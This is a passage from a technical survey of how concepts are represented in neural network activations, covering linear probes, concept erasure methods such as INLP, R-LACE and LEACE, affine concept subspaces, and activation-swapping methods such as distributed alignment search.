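Some of this overlap probably comes from the biographies themselves. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) reports that 85% of the surgeons in this dataset are men and 91% of the nurses are women. The average activations for surgeons' and nurses' biographies will therefore differ in gender as well as profession, and any estimator that relies on those averages will pick up both.

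A probe's accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. Suppose one score is 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses, and a second score adds 0.5 to the first for men. The second score is 1 or 1.5 for surgeons and 0 or 0.5 for nurses, so both scores separate the professions perfectly, but only the second changes with the person's gender.

Klein measured how much this happens in Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, by building 70 linear readouts that told surgeons from nurses, using different layers and fitting methods. In the training biographies, gender matched the stereotype 90% of the time. Of the 70 readouts, 65 had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from the best one's. Klein then had another language model rewrite the biographies so that only the person's gender changed. This shifted the profession scores of those 65 readouts by 9% to 42% of the usual gap between surgeons and nurses, depending on the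 readout.

When Klein balanced gender across the two professions in the training texts, the average shift nearly vanished. Without balanced texts, removing the average gender difference within each profession from the activations before training the probe reduced the shift from 22% to 7%, with no loss of accuracy. Both remedies require someone to think of gender beforehand and label it.

### Speech sounds and speakers in HuBERT

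The HuBERT model turns recorded speech into a series of vectors, one for each short slice of sound. Naowarat and colleagues used recordings of 40 people to estimate one subspace for 39 phones, the individual sounds of speech, and another for the speaker's identity. They then trained and tested the probes on recordings of 40 other people, which contained the same phones.

LEACE's subspace captured phone information fairly well. A probe was 82.6% accurate inside the subspace, compared with 87.8% on the whole activation. Outside the subspace, accuracy fell to 29.6%, which is still above the 7.8% expected from guessing, so the zero-leakage guarantee did not carry over to new recordings. Logistic regression's subspace retained more phone information, with 87.0% accuracy, but removing it had little effect, as a probe was still 85.6% accurate on what remained.

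No estimator found a subspace that contained all the information about speaker identity. With LEACE, new speakers could be identified with 48.9% accuracy from inside the speaker subspace and 54.4% from outside it, compared with 79.9% from the full representation. The speaker and phone subspaces were still well disentangled. Erasing the speaker subspace raised the phone error rate only from 12.2% to 12.5%, and erasing the phone subspace raised the speaker error rate from 20.1% to 21.2%. An experimenter who measured only this interference would have missed the leakage and judged the speaker subspace excellent.

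To test whether the new speakers caused the leakage, the researchers estimated the speaker subspace from the same recordings that trained the probes. Leakage fell to chance, so they would not have seen the failure with a two-way split.

They also tried estimating the subspace from 1,172 speakers. With 40 dimensions, this raised retention to 60.9% and lowered leakage to 39.7%. With 500 dimensions, retention rose to 77.4% and leakage fell to 6.9%. But HuBERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, and the larger subspace also captured much of the information about phones, which a probe could now predict from it with a 30.2% error rate. The directions that distinguish one group of 40 people evidently differ from those that distinguish another. The same problem probably arises for any concept whose values nobody can list in full, such as faces.

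### A concept as a cloud of probes

A probe's direction also depends on which texts are in its training set. *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes describing a concept by a distribution of directions, called a Gaussian concept subspace.

For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "tennis tournament", one study had GPT-4o write 5,000 texts about the concept and 5,000 about other things. It drew 1,000 texts of each kind at random, trained a logistic regression probe on them, and repeated this 1,000 times. It calculated the mean and variance of each entry of the weight vector across the 1,000 probes and treated the entries as independent. This defines a Gaussian distribution over directions, from which new ones can be drawn.

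Pairs of trained probes for "bird" typically had a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9. Pairs of directions drawn from within one standard deviation of the mean had a similarity above 0.93, and these directions classified texts about as well as the trained probes or slightly better.

The evidence that the cloud helps with steering is weak. Zhao and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B for angry film reviews and steered it towards joyful ones, and GPT-4o rated the results for joy from 0 to 10. The best average rating was 2.98 with directions from within one standard deviation of the cloud's mean, 3.02 with a single probe trained on all the texts, and 1.80 with the difference in means. At those settings, reviews steered with the cloud's directions were less repetitive and chaotic than those steered with the single probe (4.9 against 5.9, where lower is better).

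But the researchers steered with the average of the directions they drew, not with individual directions. Averaging many draws from a symmetric distribution gives roughly its centre, however wide the range, so the experiment in effect tested an average of 1,000 probes. The best scores for ranges of one to five standard deviations, which run from 2.46 to 2.98, therefore probably differ mostly by chance.

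The cloud also spreads a little in every dimension, so it is not a subspace in the usual sense. Its width reflects how much a probe changes when the sample of texts changes, which need not indicate how many dimensions the concept has.

### Affine subspaces for concepts with many values

A concept such as "animals" has too many values for one direction to represent. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* (ICML 2026) models such concepts as affine subspaces. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with about nine variants and competing methods on animals, countries, vehicles, plants, weekdays and years.

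Every point in an affine subspace has the form Lq + b. The offset b is the average activation for the whole concept, the columns of L are perpendicular directions, and q gives the distance along each one. One way to find L is to take the difference between the average activations for every pair of values, such as lion and owl, and keep the few directions that account for most of these differences. Other methods use the weights of a probe, or PCA on the activations.

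To test a subspace, Appapogu and colleagues drew random points from it and mixed each one into the model's activation while the model answered an unrelated prompt. If the subspace captures "animals", the answers should all mention animals, and many different ones. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 on whether they expressed the concept, were fluent and followed the prompt. A fourth score measured the variety of values mentioned. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, which is low if any of them is low.

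| Approach | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Affine subspace (pairwise differences) | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| One direction (difference in means) | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Random points around the average | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |

The affine subspaces scored higher than single directions in all four models, but the extra dimensions were not the main reason. Scores changed little between 1 and 16 dimensions but dropped without the offset. Part of the offset's advantage may be unrelated to the concept. Without the offset, the random points centre on the origin, so mixing them in weakens any average component that all activations share, and the model may perform worse for that reason alone.

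The directions also matter, at least in three of the models. Scattering points in every direction around the same offset kept the score high only in the smallest model. In Qwen, this procedure reduced fluency to 0.27 out of 2, which suggests that many of the points were unlike any natural activation.

The subspaces also generalized to held-out values. In Gemma-3-1B, the affine subspace produced 72 mentions of animals that were missing from its training data, compared with 41 for the single direction. For weekdays, the curves from the previous section scored higher than the best affine subspace in Gemma-3-27B (1.93 against 1.84) but lower in Llama (1.71 against 1.81). If a user only wants text about animals, asking the model for it works better than any of these methods in every model except the smallest.

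### Whether a concept has only one subspace

Some disagreement between estimates is noise, which more data will reduce. *From Stories to Features* (2026) split the stories for each of 1,036 concepts into two halves, each with 500 stories per pole, and built a vector from each half. In all three models tested, the distance from each concept to its nearest neighbour was at least 2.4 times the estimated noise in the concept's own direction. So a concept's direction is quite stable, given enough texts and a fixed method.

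However, more data won't make different methods agree. The four-point example has no noise, yet the probe and the difference in means point in different directions. In BERT, redundancy adds to the disagreement, because a probe can predict gender from just one of the several places where it is encoded.

Steering may not identify a concept's direction either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that later layers may be insensitive to some directions. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to the entries of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then adding v + v₀ has the same effect as adding v, to first order, so we can't determine from the model's behaviour which of them is the concept's direction.

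The argument is sound wherever such a v₀ exists, but their experiments give it only weak support. They added random vectors of length 1 to steering vectors and found little change in the output, which is unsurprising if the steering vectors were much longer. They also found that two sentiment vectors for Llama with a cosine similarity of −0.54 had similar effects, but a simpler explanation is that neither vector had much effect.

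*MAxBench* offers better evidence that behavioural results don't determine which method to choose. Its five methods calculate an affine subspace in different ways, but their average scores differed by at most 0.10 in any model, which is less than the variation between splits of the data.

Non-uniqueness matters most for claims about a concept's geometry. Naowarat and colleagues note that studies of concept geometry have mostly used estimators that aim for high retention, including the LDA directions on which Park and colleagues based their reported simplices. If a network represents the same concept in several subspaces, an angle or simplex measured in one may not appear in the others. Naowarat and colleagues recommend checking both retention and leakage before interpreting a subspace's structure, because low leakage indicates that little of the concept lies outside it.

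## Removing a concept by projection

Researchers erase concepts from activations mainly to make models fairer or to test whether a model uses a concept. For fairness, they might stop a classifier that screens job applications from relying on gender. To test whether a model uses a concept, they remove it and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Both purposes require removing the whole concept and little else. Deleting a single probe's direction doesn't remove the whole concept. Naowarat and colleagues found that a new probe could still predict gender from BERT's activations almost perfectly afterwards.

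### Repeating the removal

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) responded in *Null It Out* by repeating the deletion. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe for the concept and projects every activation onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors for which the probe outputs zero. It then trains a new probe on the projected activations and repeats the process until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label.

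One test of INLP used GloVe vectors for 7,500 words that leaned towards "he", 7,500 that leaned towards "she" and 7,500 neutral words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds reduced it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions picked by hand, from pairs such as "woman" and "man", reduced it only to 80.7%. But INLP also removed other information. On 768-dimensional BERT vectors for biographies, it used 300 probes, and accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

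We can't infer how many dimensions a concept has from the number of rounds that INLP needs, so the team's conclusion that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions doesn't follow. The four activations from the previous section show why. The points (3, 2) and (−1, −2) have the concept, and (1, 2) and (−3, −2) lack it. Removing the first probe's direction, (1, −1), leaves the concept partly readable and all four points on a diagonal line. The second probe can only point along this line, so removing its direction sends every point to (0, 0). INLP has now deleted both dimensions, although deleting the horizontal axis alone would have removed the concept.

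### A game against the probe

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) traced this waste to INLP's choice of direction. In linear regression, INLP removes the direction given by the best predictor's weights, which is (1, −1) in the four-point example. It should instead remove the direction given by the covariance between the activations and the label, which is (1, 0).

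R-LACE treats erasure as a game between two players. One chooses a probe's weights to predict the concept as well as possible, and the other chooses a projection that removes k directions to make the prediction as bad as possible. Projection matrices are hard to optimise over because the average of two of them is usually not a projection, so R-LACE also allows matrices that only partly remove a direction. It then improves each player's choice in small alternating steps. In practice, the final matrix is close to a true projection.

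On the GloVe words, removing one direction with R-LACE brought linear accuracy close to 50%, while INLP had not reached chance after 20. The results for BERT's biographies, as percentages, were similar:

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 99.32 | 79.14 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 98.98 | 79.09 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.21 | 71.94 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.48 | 78.86 |
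| Guessing the most common label | 53.52 | 30.0 |

The researchers also applied R-LACE to the raw pixels of small photographs of faces. When they erased "glasses", the projection added something like sunglasses to every face. Erasure makes inputs with and without the concept look alike, but it does not necessarily make them all look as if they lack the concept.

R-LACE still has to search for its projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) projects out the difference in class means without a search. This single projection removed gender information from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

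### Why equal means are enough

Belrose and colleagues (2023) explained in *LEACE* why one projection can be enough. Activations are linearly guarded for a concept if no linear predictor of it achieves a lower loss than the best constant prediction. They proved that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation, or equivalently, when every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

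One half of the proof starts with any linear predictor and replaces its prediction for each activation with its average prediction for that activation's class. For a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers, this can't increase the average loss. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction for a class equals its prediction at the class mean. If all the class means coincide, these averages are all equal, so a constant prediction does at least as well as the predictor.

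The guarantee applies to a classifier's loss and doesn't extend to its accuracy. Suppose each activation is a single number, with values 2, −1 and −1 for texts that have the concept and −2, 1 and 1 for texts that lack it. Both groups have a mean of zero, so logistic regression learns to predict the same probability for every text. Yet a rule that predicts the concept is present whenever the value is negative is right for four of the six texts.

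### The smallest edit

LEACE makes the class means coincide while moving the activations as little as possible. Suppose an edit subtracts A(x − μ) from each activation x, where A is a matrix and μ is the mean of all activations. For a concept with two values, the class means coincide after the edit only if Ad = d, where d is the difference between the original class means.

We can choose each row of A separately. Row i, written aᵢ, must satisfy aᵢ·d = dᵢ, where dᵢ is the ith entry of d. It changes entry i of the activations by a mean squared amount of aᵢᵀΣaᵢ. Under the constraint, this amount is smallest when Σaᵢ is a multiple of d, which gives aᵢ = dᵢΣ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d). Stacking the rows gives the LEACE formula:

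x′ = x − d · (dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

The fraction is a reading of the concept along the direction Σ⁻¹d, and the edit subtracts that multiple of d.

In the four-point example, μ is (0, 0), d is (2, 0), and Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). Then Σ⁻¹d = (2, −2) and dᵀΣ⁻¹d = 4, so the formula subtracts x₁ − x₂ from the first entry and leaves the second unchanged. This is the same edit as in the previous section, and it moves the points to (2, 2) and (−2, −2). Each point moves by 1, so the mean squared distance is 1. Setting the first entry to zero also makes the classes coincide, but it moves the points by a mean squared distance of 5.

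This difference doesn't matter if we train a new linear model on the edited points. Both edits discard the horizontal direction, so the vertical entry alone determines where each point lands. A linear model can therefore make the same predictions from the points after either edit. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved more generally, in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, that if two projections discard the same directions, a linear model retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after either.

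The difference between LEACE and the larger edit does matter when the rest of the network stays fixed. Suppose the next layer uses the first entry, whose original values are 3 and −1 for the points with the concept and 1 and −3 for the others. LEACE changes these to 2, −2, 2 and −2, whereas the larger edit changes them all to zero. The difference also matters if the new model is regularised, because a penalty on the size of the weights makes the model sensitive to the scale and position of the points.

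### Erasing part of speech from language models

Removing a concept with k values requires removing at most k − 1 directions. Belrose and colleagues repeated an earlier test of whether BERT relies on part of speech, labelled with 18 tags such as noun and verb. LEACE therefore removed only 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a probe could still predict the tags better than chance. When the researchers edited one layer at a time, LEACE had little effect on BERT's word predictions until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, whereas INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. INLP removed so much other information that its result is poor evidence of where BERT uses part of speech.

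LEACE changes activations so little that it can be applied at every layer of larger language models, a procedure called concept scrubbing. It is fitted one layer at a time, from first to last, because an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones. In LLaMA 7B, scrubbing part of speech raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An orthogonal projection that discarded the same directions as LEACE raised the loss to 3.24, so using only that method would overestimate how much the model depends on part of speech.

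Even LEACE probably overestimates how much some models rely on part of speech. In Pythia 12B, scrubbing raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 a predictor would get using only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still do better than such a predictor, so the edits probably also produced activations that later layers couldn't process properly.

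### Preserving a chosen task

LEACE minimises the total change to the activations, regardless of which parts a task needs. Holstege and colleagues' method, SPLINCE (also called SPLICE), adds the requirement that the covariance with a chosen task label stay unchanged. It makes the smallest edit that meets this requirement and removes all covariance with the concept.

Suppose the task in the four-point example is to distinguish (3, 2) from the other three points. Like LEACE, SPLINCE must discard the horizontal direction, but it must also leave (3, 2) in place. It therefore moves every point horizontally onto the line through (0, 0) and (3, 2). The points (3, 2) and (1, 2) end up at (3, 2), and the other two end up at (−3, −2). The classes coincide again, but the mean squared movement is 2 instead of 1. LEACE would have moved (3, 2) to (2, 2), weakening its link to the task.

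Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE preserves more task information than LEACE in regularised classifiers and in language models whose last layer stays fixed. SPLINCE needs labels for the task as well as the concept, and it protects only the labelled task. It can't work if the concept and the task covary with the activations along the same direction, because it would have to both delete and keep that direction.

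### The cost of correlated directions

Projecting out one concept can remove much of another even when their directions differ. Let u and v be unit vectors for two concepts, with cosine ρ between them. Projecting v out of u leaves u − ρv, whose squared length is 1 − ρ². For example, if v = (1, 0) and u = (0.8, 0.6), then ρ is 0.8 and the projection leaves (0, 0.6), which has 36% of u's squared length.

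An oblique projection can delete v and leave u intact, but only by stretching other vectors. Because it sends v to zero and u to itself, it sends u − ρv to u, which lengthens that vector by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²). This factor is 1.67 in the example and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) proved that any linear map that deletes v and leaves u intact must stretch some vector by at least this much. In early scrubbing experiments, LEACE stretched the activations in some models so much that the outputs stopped being valid numbers, and Belrose and colleagues had to blend in some of the orthogonal projection.

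Samanta and colleagues measured the damage in 30 small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. They fixed features A and B in opposite directions, which is the worst case. They scored detection of B by the chance that an input with B gets a higher reading than one without it, so 0.5 means no detection. LEACE lowered this score from 0.853 to 0.502 but more than doubled the error in reconstructing A, from 0.0203 to 0.0440.

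Training only the output weights to suppress B left A's error unchanged, but the compressed numbers still contained the information about B. Restoring a single saved constant in the output layer brought detection back to 0.82. Real networks may not contain features that are so perfectly opposed, but the projection formula applies to any pair that overlaps.

In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) separate two concepts before erasing one of them. They use LEACE to measure the interference between the concepts, train a transformation of the activations that reduces it, and then erase the unwanted concept from the result. Across their datasets and erasure methods, this raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by an average of 21.89 points, with similar leakage. The original network may not be able to process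 the transformed vectors, so the method is more useful for training a new classifier than for editing a running model.

### Leakage within a profession

Labels can also be correlated. The 2020 INLP paper warned that erasure might hide gender across a whole dataset but leave it detectable within a group such as nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this conditional leakage and proves that it is sometimes unavoidable.

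If profession and gender are associated, an edit that linearly guards gender overall must either destroy the linear signal for profession or leave gender linearly readable within at least one profession. Suppose that 80% of the men in a dataset and 20% of the women are surgeons, and that everyone else is a nurse. If an edit gives men and women the same mean activation within each profession, their overall means still differ by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the difference between the surgeon and nurse means. To make the overall means equal as well, the edit would have to equalize the surgeon and nurse means, which would remove the linear signal for profession. SPLINCE preserves this signal by design, so it must leave conditional leakage in such cases.

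Someone who knows a person's profession can guess their gender without seeing any activations. In this example, ranking people by profession alone would put a random man above a random woman 80% of the time, counting ties as half. Editing the activations cannot prevent such guesses, and He and colleagues argue that an audit should measure how much the activations add to a guess based on profession.

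LEACE left conditional leakage in all four image models tested on 85 pairs of facial attributes. In a test on chest X-rays, the permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was still detectable from the edited activations. On their own, the activations predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis did, and that comparison alone might suggest that they were safe to share.

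Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the means within each task label instead of overall. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic performance that LEACE had lost, and its conditional leakage stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. The leakage result does not show that TC-LEACE hides the tube better than LEACE.

Conditional leakage may also explain a result in the LEACE paper. Before the edit, a profession classifier's success rates for men and women in the same profession differed by about 0.198. Erasing gender reduced the gap to 0.084, but refitting the classifier to the edited activations raised it to 0.158. The edit had equalised men and women overall but not within each profession, so the new classifier could still detect gender differences among people with the same job.

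### New texts and nonlinear probes

LEACE equalises the class means of the texts used to fit it. New texts will have slightly different means, which is why Naowarat and colleagues still found some leakage on new biographies and much more with new speakers.

Nonlinear classifiers can still recover a concept after projection has hidden it from linear ones. After INLP reduced linear accuracy on the GloVe words to chance, a small neural network recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, and after R-LACE two nonlinear classifiers exceeded 90%. Two classes can share a mean and still differ in spread or shape, and linear guardedness doesn't rule out such differences. INLP and R-LACE are therefore safest when applied just before a network's final linear layer, because any nonlinear layers after the edit might recover the concept.

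*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, a method for matching the classes' whole distributions. It learns an orthogonal projection that keeps r dimensions. The training loss compares how similar activations are within each class and between classes, where similarity decreases with distance. With unlimited data, this loss is zero only if the classes' distributions are identical. The method works better after LEACE has removed the difference in means.

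A single linear projection has to delete many dimensions when a concept's encoding is nonlinear. When LEOPARD kept 150 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representations of biographies, a nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, but its accuracy on profession also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping 50 dimensions lowered both accuracies to 54.1%. Two earlier methods that use neural networks as erasers, FaRM and KRaM, left gender at 58.8% and 56.4% and profession at 55.6% and 51.4%, so LEOPARD offered a better trade-off on the biographies. It did worse on tweets, where the goal was to hide whether the writer used African-American English. Accuracy after LEOPARD was 57.2% on dialect and 70.2% on sentiment, compared with 53.7% and 73.9% for both earlier methods.

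### Staying near natural activations

An eraser can move each activation differently instead of applying the same projection to all of them. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander and colleagues (2023) introduced IGBP, which trains a neural-network probe, moves each activation along the probe's gradient to its decision boundary, and then repeats this with new probes. IGBP does not ensure that the edited activations stay similar to those that real inputs produce.

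Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, added such a constraint. For each activation, their method finds the nearest unedited activations and applies PCA to them to find the directions in which natural activations vary nearby. It takes the gradient of a nonlinear probe, keeps only the part along these directions, and gives more weight to directions with more variation. It then reduces the activation's component along the resulting direction, moving the activation by at most a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours. It repeats these steps many times, training a new probe every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and another quick edit that removes the main difference between the classes' covariances.

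The team tested 13 language models on three concepts (gender, sycophancy and whether a response is safe), giving 39 settings. In each, they chose another concept to preserve, such as profession when erasing gender, and limited how much accuracy on it could fall. The table shows how many percentage points above guessing a new nonlinear probe scored, averaged for each method over the settings where it stayed within the limit. Obliviator is an earlier nonlinear method.

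| Method | Leakage, 1-point limit | Settings within limit | Leakage, 5-point limit | Settings within limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 | 18.6 | 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 38 | 13.7 | 39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 37 | 9.4 | 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 39 | 4.0 | 39 |
| MANCE++ without the constraint | 5.7 | 20 | 10.0 | 32 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 | 0.0 | 38 |

The zero is probably too optimistic. Iterative methods such as MANCE++ produce a series of edits, and the researchers reported the one with the least leakage on the test data. LEACE produces only one edit, so it could not benefit from this selection. The comparison with Obliviator is also hard to interpret, because another table in the paper shows Obliviator staying within the 1-point limit in only 13 settings.

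The version without the constraint is meant to show that staying near natural activations causes the improvement. But this version also replaces the separate limit on how far each activation can move with a single step size for all of them, so part of the improvement may come from better step sizes.

Avitan and colleagues also erased 40 attributes from an image model's activations for photographs of faces. When they tried to preserve the five attributes least correlated with the target, MANCE++ stayed within the limit for nearly all 40. With the five most correlated attributes, it stayed within the 1-point limit for only 19 and the 3-point limit for 34. Correlated concepts therefore remain hard to separate, even with nonlinear edits.

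MANCE also has no guarantee like LEACE's. A low score means that one kind of probe, a network with 128 hidden units, failed to detect the concept, and a different probe might succeed. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can block every nonlinear probe without damaging other information, because activations could in principle hold a concept in encrypted form.

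## Finding subspaces by swapping activations between inputs

Erasing a concept can show that a model does worse without it. Changing the concept's value allows a more precise test, because a hypothesis about how the model works then predicts a particular new answer. Researchers take the new value from the model's activation on a second input and insert it while the model processes the first. This swap is called an interchange intervention or activation patching.

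### A swap between two prompts

Suppose the base prompt is "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the source prompt is the same except that it begins "John and Mary". GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, almost always completes such prompts correctly, so it answers "Mary" to both. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues found evidence that the model detects whether the repeated name, John, came first or second in the opening sentence, then copies the name from the other position. The position of the repeated name is a causal variable, an intermediate quantity that the hypothesised algorithm computes. Its value is "second" for the base prompt and "first" for the source prompt.

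Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used pairs like this one. They ran the model on the source prompt and stored its activation at the last token. They then ran it on the base prompt, replacing part of the activation at the same token and layer with the corresponding part of the stored one. If this part carries the variable, the model should behave as if the repeated name had come first, and copy the name in second place, "John". Neither prompt produces "John" on its own, so a successful swap can't have merely copied the source prompt's answer.

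The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of input pairs for which the model's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's answer after the same change to its variable. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable indicates that interventions have the same effect in the network and in the algorithm. The same paper shows that several algorithms can match the same network, so a perfect score doesn't single out one of them.

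### Distributed alignment search

Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) to learn which part of the activation to swap. DAS first rotates the activations, so that each coordinate measures distance along a new axis. It then replaces the first k coordinates of the base activation with those of the source activation, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. The training loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the answer that the algorithm predicts. Gradient descent adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights. The researchers then measure IIA on held-out pairs.

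The swap turns the base activation x into x + P(s − x), where s is the source activation and P is the projection onto the first k of the new axes. For example, if k is 1, the learned direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), the base activation is (3, 1) and the source activation is (1, 5), then their components along v are 2.6 and 4.6. The swap therefore adds 2v to the base activation and gives (4.2, 2.6), which has the source's component along v and the base's component perpendicular to v.

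The user of DAS has to choose k, usually by trying several values. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns k during training. It gives each rotated coordinate a mask value between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the source's value to use, and trains these mask values along with the rotation.

One of the original tests of DAS used a small network that receives four objects and outputs "true" if comparing the first two gives the same result ("same" or "different") as comparing the last two. For the objects A, A, B, C, the results are "same" and "different", so the correct output is "false". Swapping in "different" for the first pair should change the output to "true". DAS found subspaces for such comparisons with perfect scores.

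It also found a perfect match in a network that judged whether one word entails another, but that subspace could be split into parts that encoded the identities of the two words. A variable can therefore get a perfect score even when the network stores more detailed information from which the variable can be worked out.

### What RAVEL and MIB ask of a subspace

Jing Huang and colleagues released the RAVEL benchmark in 2024 to test whether a subspace holds one attribute of an entity and no others. Suppose a method proposes a subspace for a city's country, and we copy its values from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. The model should now answer "Japan" if the Paris prompt asks for the country, but still answer "Europe" if it asks for the continent. RAVEL averages the scores for both requirements, so a method can't do well by swapping the whole activation.

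This is a strict version of separate editability. If a model computed a city's continent from its country, changing the country would also change the continent, so the subspace would fail the second requirement even if it captured the country perfectly. Huang and colleagues got their best results from a variant of DAS that trains on both requirements at once.

MIB, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, has one track for finding the components and connections that perform a task and another for locating causal variables. In the second track, the task is to select which features of an activation to swap for a given variable, such as the position of a name. DAS did best. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than the individual entries of the activation, although they can be trained without the expected answers.

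### A small subspace for in-context learning

Researchers can also calculate a subspace directly and then test it with swaps. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, did this for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They gave Llama-3-8B twelve examples of a relation, such as countries paired with their capitals, followed by a new country. They also made a corrupted version of the prompt that broke the relation, for instance by shuffling the answers among the examples.

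The researchers estimated the subspace at the last token in layer 30 of 32. They computed the covariance between the activations and the output vectors of the correct answers, the fixed vectors the model uses to score tokens. They kept the fewest directions that accounted for 98% of this covariance, which gave 68 to 73 dimensions out of 4,096 across 34 relations. The table shows the results of inserting activations from the clean prompts into runs on the corrupted ones.

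| Part inserted | Accuracy | Share of lost accuracy restored |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| The 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| The whole activation | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| Clean prompt, for comparison | 66.0% | 100% |

In another experiment, Tang and colleagues tried to replace one relation with another. Swapping the learned subspace made the model follow the new relation in 58.8% of cases. The rate was 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size, 3.3% for a subspace estimated from an unrelated task, and 2.5% with no swap.

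These results show that much of what the model needs for its answer lies in a small part of the activation, but are weaker evidence that this part represents the task. The clean and corrupted prompts end with the same question, and by layer 30 the clean activation may already contain the answer. The subspace might then encode "Paris" rather than "give the capital", especially since the researchers used the output vectors of the correct answers to find it.

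The controls don't settle whether the subspace carries the relation or the answer. A random 73-dimensional subspace keeps, on average, under 2% of the squared length of the difference between two activations, so we would expect it to fail. A subspace fitted to the answers of an unrelated task would probably fail either way. A better test would copy the activation's component in the subspace from a prompt about Japan's capital into a prompt about France's language. An output of "Paris" would indicate that the subspace carries the relation, while "Tokyo" would indicate that it carries the answer.

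The finding that the complement restores nothing also depends on the set-up. Tang and colleagues started from a prompt without examples and added only the part of the change that lay outside the subspace. Accuracy was 39% with the change produced by one example and 58% with the change produced by twelve. The subspace gave higher accuracy, 51% and about 66%, but the complement evidently contained useful information too.

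Results in other tests were mixed. In Qwen2.5-7B, 45 of 3,584 dimensions restored 83.7% of the lost accuracy, while inserting the complement lowered accuracy from 32.5% to 21.0%. In a task where Llama had to infer from examples whether to translate into French or Spanish, a 92-dimensional subspace restored only 40.5%, compared with 72.0% for the whole activation.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping a subspace can produce the predicted answer even if the network doesn't normally use that subspace. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is disconnected, meaning that it differs between the two inputs but later layers ignore it. The second is dormant, meaning that it affects the output but is the same for both inputs. Let the base activation be (−1, 0) and the source activation (1, 0), and let the output equal the second entry. Swapping the whole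 activation leaves the output at 0.

If we now swap only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, the two inputs' projections onto v differ by √2, so the swap adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to the base activation and gives (0, 1). The output jumps from 0 to 1. The inputs differ only in the disconnected entry, but the swap also changes the dormant entry to 1, a value neither input produces there. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that several common interventions, including swaps, move activations outside their natural range.

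DAS searches for any direction that produces the predicted answer, so it can find diagonals like this one. Makelov and colleagues looked for one in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 entries but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributed little to the task with John and Mary. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the residual stream after the same layer, which carries the name's position to later attention heads.

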